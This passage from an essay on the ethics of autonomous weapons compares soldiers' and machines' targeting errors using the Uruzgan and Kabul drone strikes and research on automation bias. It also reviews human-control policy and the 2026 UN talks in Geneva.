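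Their answer is that an autonomous weapon, unlike a missile, chooses its victims. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser rely on the same distinction, so their objection doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it, but does apply to a mine that can detect children and not explode under them. They accept this, and say that the objection has to be weighed against the more sophisticated mine's better discrimination. Skerker and colleagues likewise accept that unsophisticated weapons are only tools. Anyone who finds it absurd that enabling a mine to spare children could make it worse in any respect has a reason to reject both arguments.

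### A better chance of survival

Suppose an army is justified in attacking a position held by 100 enemy soldiers. If it sends troops, 40 of the defenders will survive. If it sends autonomous weapons, which are better at recognising surrender, 80 will survive. A defender who doesn't know whether he will be among the survivors is twice as likely to live if the army sends the autonomous weapons, so he would almost certainly prefer that.

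Sparrow considers a similar argument about civilians who would rather face drones than a ground assault, and replies that a choice between two threats from the same people isn't meaningful consent. This is true when the attackers have no right to attack. A man who would rather meet a pickpocket than a mugger hasn't agreed to give up his wallet. But if the army is entitled to attack the position either way, the defenders can object only to the method, and they prefer the machines.

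The targets' preference matters because respect, dignity and the martial contract are all supposed to protect them. It would be strange to protect a man's dignity by halving his chance of survival. Someone might reply that people can't waive certain rights, just as they can't sell themselves into slavery, but we forbid such sales largely to protect people from a terrible life.

The objections are more persuasive if exactly the same people would die whether a machine or a soldier carried out the attack. The main reason to use the machine would then be the safety of the attacker's own troops.

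### Can an institution supply the reasons?

Another reply is that the reasons for a killing belong to the army or state that deploys the weapon. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that soldiers act for the ends of a political community rather than their own, and that commanders share responsibility for what they do. He discusses Steven Green, a US soldier in Iraq who helped to rape a 14-year-old girl and murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. Schieman thinks Green was fully to blame, and that his superiors were also at fault for keeping him on duty after he had told a combat stress team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Similarly, people who delegate killing to a machine are responsible for recognising its limitations.

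Schieman and Schulzke are writing about responsibility, which Schulzke argues a chain of command can divide. But their view suggests an answer to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, which is that the weapon doesn't need reasons of its own because the state has a reason to fight and the commander has a reason to destroy a column of tanks.

This works well for tanks but less well for people, who may surrender after the launch. Still, soldiers' own reasons are often as general as their commander's. A sniper may know nothing about a man except that he is wearing an enemy uniform.

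Anyone who says the institution's reasons are enough must say the same about the racist soldier, whose army had an excellent reason to resist the invasion. On this view, his hatred didn't make the killings any more wrong. That is plausible if we are asking what he did to the invaders, and we can still think he is a terrible person.

### Sparing a lawful target

A perfect soldier might also hold fire when she is allowed to shoot. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer collects stories of soldiers who did this. Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. George Orwell, in the Spanish Civil War, didn't shoot a half-dressed man running along a trench and holding up his trousers. Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer, couldn't bring himself to shoot an Austrian who had just lit a cigarette. These enemies were all lawful targets,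 as Scharre thinks the girl with the goats was.

A programmer could tell a weapon to spare anyone who is bathing or undressed. Mercy means choosing not to harm someone out of concern for them, so the weapon wouldn't be showing mercy, but the people who wrote the rule might be. Similarly, when a government declares an amnesty, the prisoners receive mercy from the government even though the guard who unlocks their cells is only following instructions.

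Whether a rule for holding fire is merciful depends partly on the motive behind it. If soldiers spare one lawful target in 20 out of pity, a machine that holds fire at random one time in 20 would spare the same proportion. Nobody would call that mercy, although the men it spared would benefit just as much.

Graves would not shoot the man in the bath, but he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who did. A weapon with a rule against shooting bathers would have spared the man, along with every other bather, so the rule might have been better for him than Graves's mercy. Pity is unreliable, and soldiers may feel it less readily for enemies who don't look like them.

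A rule that covered all three men would be much harder to write. A rule against shooting undressed soldiers would not protect the Austrian with his cigarette, but it would protect a gunner who has undressed in the heat and is still firing. Adding exceptions leads back to the problem of codifying moral judgement.

Commanders might never write such a rule. The man in the bath will soon be dressed and armed again, so from a headquarters the case for shooting him looks the same as for any other soldier. Orwell had gone to Spain to shoot fascists, and he decided against shooting one of them only when he saw the man holding up his trousers.

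MacIntosh considers a similar point from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Someone who plans a killing may find when the moment comes that they can't go through with it, and may learn from this that mercy was the right choice. He replies that if a commander foresaw the compassion and decided to go ahead anyway, feeling it later is no reason to call off the attack. He adds that people can learn from an attack afterwards by watching film of it or talking to witnesses. That might lead them to write a better rule for future attacks, but it would be too late to help the person already killed.

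## Do human soldiers judge better, and what does human control add?

Graves, Orwell and Lussu show soldiers at their most humane. Whether people should keep the decision to kill also depends on how they judge when frightened or overconfident. US military investigators have examined two such cases closely.

### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles travelling together in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. The passengers were civilians, but a drone crew in Nevada had watched them for more than three hours and mistaken them for Taliban fighters on their way to attack a US special forces team. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead. Village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four, according to David Cloud's reconstruction in the Los Angeles Times, *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (2011).

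Cloud worked from a transcript of the crew's conversations. Analysts watching the same video in Florida reported that they could see children. The pilot and camera operator in Nevada doubted this and complained that the analysts were quicker to report a child than a rifle. When the crew of another aircraft asked whether these were toddlers or teenagers, the Nevada crew replied that they were adolescents, probably in their early teens. Someone on the radio remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

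Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's investigation, found that the drone crew ignored or played down evidence that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed two command posts for failing to give the ground commander the analysis he needed. The commander approved the strike without clearly understanding who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

The crew changed their description from "children" to "adolescents", which sounded more like fighters, without any new evidence about what the children were doing. Even if the crew had been right about the ages, being 13 does not count as participating in hostilities.

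### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, US forces in Afghanistan were expecting another attack on Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans three days earlier. Intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. US forces followed one with a drone for about eight hours, then fired a missile at it in the courtyard of a house. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

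Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, presented his findings that November. He blamed errors in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information to fit what one already believes. Once the team had linked the car to the expected attack, Ahmadi's ordinary errands looked suspicious. The New York Times found that containers the military had taken for explosives probably held water. Said also found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss at the time. He found no violation of the law of war.

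White Corollas are very common in Kabul, so the match with the intelligence report was weak evidence. Eight hours of watching should have made up for this, but an aid worker's errands can look like a bomber's from the air, and the team seems to have counted each errand as further confirmation.

### What soldiers said about their own conduct

Arkin, whose ethical governor would have checked a robot's attacks against the laws of war, based his case partly on surveys of US troops. In 2006, the army's Mental Health Advisory Team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About one in ten said they had mistreated non-combatants, for instance by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily.

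| Respondents who agreed | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| They would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

These answers concern attitudes and mistreatment, so we can't infer from them how often soldiers shot civilians by mistake. A marine who wouldn't report a friend might still be careful about whom he fired at. But the surveys make it hard to assume that soldiers will normally show compassion when deciding whether to fire.

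Soldiers can also improve. *Effect of Battlefield-Ethics Training During Combat Deployment* (Warner et al., 2011) describes a US brigade in Iraq whose leaders used scenes from films to discuss ethical problems with their troops. After the training, the share of soldiers who reported damaging private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%. The study had no control group, so other changes during the deployment may explain part of the difference. Still, a fair comparison of future machines with soldiers would consider how well soldiers could be trained by then.

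### The case that machines could do better

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that robots could eventually behave better than human soldiers, though he doesn't claim they would be perfect. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait to be shot at before firing. It may also have better sensors and combine information from more of them, and it doesn't get angry, as a soldier might when a friend dies.

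He also thinks machines could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts the story they expect. His example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing.

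Erich Riesen adds an argument about the attacker's own troops in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). Remotely piloted drones already protect their operators from being shot, but operators can still suffer from what they have seen and done. Riesen thinks an army fighting a just war has a strong reason to spare them this too, provided that the weapons reliably comply with the laws of war. He also argues that an army with no soldiers to protect could fight with non-lethal weapons, which would save civilians and enemy soldiers as well. Having autonomous weapons would not guarantee that an army chose non-lethal ones.

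In *The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary person who sees accurately, reasons well, controls their emotions and always does what they have decided to do. Decades of psychological research have found that real people do not meet this standard, and combat makes their ordinary failings worse.

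Some critics don't idealise soldiers. The former Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, which begins with his platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. But Heller is right about arguments that treat a human decision as a safeguard without asking how well people decide.

The two drone strikes support Arkin only in part. The people operating the drones were in no personal danger, so removing the need for self-preservation wouldn't have prevented either mistake. Software might have prevented the Uruzgan strike by keeping the analysts' report of children, in their original words, in front of the commander, and the Kabul strike by searching every frame of the video for people. Neither task would have required the power to fire. An autonomous weapon that used a white Corolla as its target profile would have made the same mistake as the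 Kabul team, and would have made it sooner.

### The same conditions

A comparison between soldiers and machines is of little use unless both face the same cases. A machine that recognises surrender in 99% of test films may do much worse in smoke, so it would be unfair to compare that figure with the record of exhausted soldiers at a checkpoint. It would be equally unfair to compare a machine's worst results with the judgement of a rested officer who has plenty of time.

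Armies would also use autonomous weapons and soldiers in different places. Suppose autonomous weapons attack radars in a desert and soldiers search houses in a city. The weapons will kill fewer civilians even if they are much worse than soldiers at recognising them. Any weapon should be compared with what the army would otherwise have done in the same place, which might be sending soldiers, using a remotely piloted drone, or not attacking.

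### One fault in every copy

Soldiers make different mistakes from one another, whereas copies of a weapon share their software. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each meet a man with a broken leg who is surrendering, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing to recognise the surrender. About ten of the men will die, and the total will almost certainly be under 25.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the software of an autonomous weapon can't recognise this kind of surrender at all. If 1,000 copies each meet one man surrendering this way, the expected number of deaths is again ten, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that all 1,000 men die. An expected-value calculation treats the two armies as equal unless someone adds a penalty for disasters. An enemy who discovered such a fault could also exploit it everywhere at once, for example by placing objects that cause the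 weapons to attack civilians.

Shared software, however, has the advantage that engineers can correct every copy once they find a fault, while each new group of soldiers has to learn the lesson again. McHale described in 2010 how a crew dismissed evidence that didn't fit its expectations, and Said found much the same in 2021. The advantage shrinks with each attack that happens before anyone notices the fault, so it is greatest when somebody checks the results of every strike.

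### Cheaper strikes

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. If an army makes 100 strikes using soldiers and 10% hit a civilian by mistake, it makes ten mistakes. If autonomous weapons halve the error rate but are so cheap and safe to use that the army makes 300 strikes, it makes 15 mistakes.

The extra strikes might be justified if they stopped attacks on other civilians. But Arkin's comparison is about how each attack goes, not the number of attacks, which leaders decide. Lavender had a similar effect while humans were still part of the decision, because it supplied far more targets than analysts had found by hand.

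### Does anyone have the data?

To compare soldiers and machines fairly, researchers would need to show both the same scenes, with the same information and time limit, and know independently who in each scene was a fighter. They would have to count missed fighters as well as civilians wrongly marked as targets, because a soldier who never fired would wrongly target no civilians. They would also need separate results for children, medics, people surrendering and any other group for which the average might be misleading.

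If soldiers wrongly mark 2% of civilians as targets and a machine marks 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 civilians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Showing the soldiers and the machine the same scenes would reduce that number somewhat. An army could film that many scenes with actors, though the soldiers judging them would not be afraid for their lives.

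No published trial seems to have done this for attacks on people. The Maven figures come closest, but they concern tanks and leave out false alarms.

Records from real wars don't provide a reliable human error rate. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times Magazine investigation. They found that one in five strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the US-led coalition acknowledged. In *In Search of Answers* (2020), the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute reviewed 228 US military investigations of civilian harm and found that investigators had visited the site in only 16%. If estimates of the human error rate can differ by a factor of 30, nobody can say with confidence whether a machine's error rate is lower.

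Armed forces may have better results that they keep secret. Until they publish any, Arkin's claim that machines could outperform soldiers remains a reasonable hypothesis, as does the claim that machines would do worse.

### When people trust the machine too much

Many governments hope to avoid this choice by having software find the targets and a person approve each strike. This works only if the person notices when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation without looking for other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it.

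Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simulated flying task that required them to watch several gauges. Some had a computer that told them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers warned these students that the computer could be wrong but said the gauges were always right.

When the computer failed to mention a problem, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer on the same events. When it told students to do something that the gauges showed to be wrong, they did it about 65% of the time. In both cases, the students had all the information they needed to catch the error.

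Students in a simulator differ from officers choosing targets, but trained soldiers have made similar mistakes. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide, and that their training had focused on reacting to threats rather than spotting false alarms.

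Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human analyst or an AI system. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they report that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew the most were more balanced. Training may therefore help, although a short course could lead a sceptical officer to rely on AI too much.

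### Speed and volume

An officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets could review 180 an hour, but he would not have time to find out whether a phone had changed owners.

A military can review large numbers of targets carefully if it assigns enough officers. If a proper review takes an hour, 1,000 targets require 1,000 hours, or 125 officers working eight hours each. Central Command, however, had cut its civilian-harm team before the war with Iran. A shortage of review time can therefore result from staffing decisions, even when commanders describe it as a demand of modern war. Adding officers doesn't solve the problem in missile defence, where each decision must be made within a minute.

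As a targeting system becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can also become harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, people caught many of these misses if they could correct a hasty answer. An officer who has approved 99 correct targets in a row may likewise have stopped expecting the next one to be a civilian, but he can't correct a hasty approval after the missile has hit.

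### Approving a score or judging a case

An officer who sees a score of 0.97 beside a required minimum of 0.95 can check that the first number is larger, but the software could do that without him. To judge the case, he would have to ask who the person might be, what else could explain the evidence, and whether there is a way to avoid killing them. If a taxi driver visits a house that fighters use, the officer would have to consider that the man might be there for work.

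Going back to the hypothetical district shows how much this matters. Three reviewers with different habits would handle the system's marks there as follows.

| Reviewer | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every mark above the minimum score | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Rejects half the marks at random | 47.5 | 99 | 32% |
| Uses independent evidence to reject 90% of civilians and, by mistake, 10% of fighters | 85.5 | 19.8 | 81% |

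The second reviewer halves the number of civilians killed, but only because he halves the number of strikes. He would look conscientious if we counted only his refusals. The third reviewer's refusals depend on who the people are, so a larger share of the targets he approves are correct. Even he approves strikes on almost 20 civilians, so a good reviewer can't make up for a system that marks so many civilians as targets.

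The third reviewer needs independent evidence, such as the original video or a report from someone who knows the village, because a summary written by the same software would repeat its mistakes. Without such evidence, extra reviewers add little, as in Minab. Recording his own view before seeing the score would also help.

The human operator also needs time, but time is not enough. The crews in Uruzgan and Kabul watched hours of live video and became more confident in a mistaken belief. Sami Said recommended giving someone in the strike team the job of questioning its conclusions, which seems a better remedy than asking everyone to be more careful.

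Finally, the officer must be free to refuse. If he can approve a target by pressing a button but has to write a page to reject it, he will probably approve more of them. A daily quota would have the same effect, as would a commander who asks only about missed fighters. Armies could measure whether review works by adding past cases with known answers to the queue, without telling reviewers which they are. Airports test their staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If officers approved most of the test cases in which the target was a civilian, the army would know their approval was a formality.

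A reviewer who has all this can consider what the score leaves out, such as whether a boy with a rifle has been abducted and could be captured instead. He may still get it wrong, but he can answer for the decision in a way that an officer who had 20 seconds can't. Someone who believes that dignity requires a considered human decision should also want this kind of review, because a glance at a score is hardly more considered than the software's calculation.

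### What governments and developers require

US policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify what levels are appropriate. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Exceptions include some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships.

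The Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The army then told its staff to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" so that units have them by the 2028 financial year.

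AI developers have also set limits. Anthropic objects that today's frontier AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but better test results could remove that objection. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in February 2026 that such weapons might eventually prove important for defence. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published terms from its own agreement with the Pentagon that bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 often doesn't require a person to approve the strike, so these terms protect people less than they might appear to.

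The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people, bans those whose effects users can't predict, and restricts the rest. In August 2026, ICRC president Spoljaric and UN secretary-general Guterres jointly appealed for binding rules. They warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". An Associated Press report in Fortune, *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026), notes that the appeal did not call for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

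### The Geneva conference

States had already agreed on some of what human control should involve. The text that government experts adopted in September 2026 calls for a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack, and ways to switch a weapon off where feasible. It also calls for safeguards against automation bias, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. A reviewer has little to check without an explanation of why software marked someone or a record of where its data came from.

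The conference that was supposed to decide what to do with this text met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document instead. It argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, as 日本時事新聞 reports. The first claim is essentially Arkin's, and testing it would require the comparison that nobody has published. Without that comparison, it is also hard to show that new limits are unnecessary.

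As a compromise, the states told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiations.

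The experts' previous mandate only let them list what an instrument might contain. They can now write one, but they have to agree by consensus, so a single state can block the result. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to call for negotiations, and five voted against. The United States, Russia, Israel and Belarus were among the five, and they belong to the convention, so each could block a protocol in 2028.
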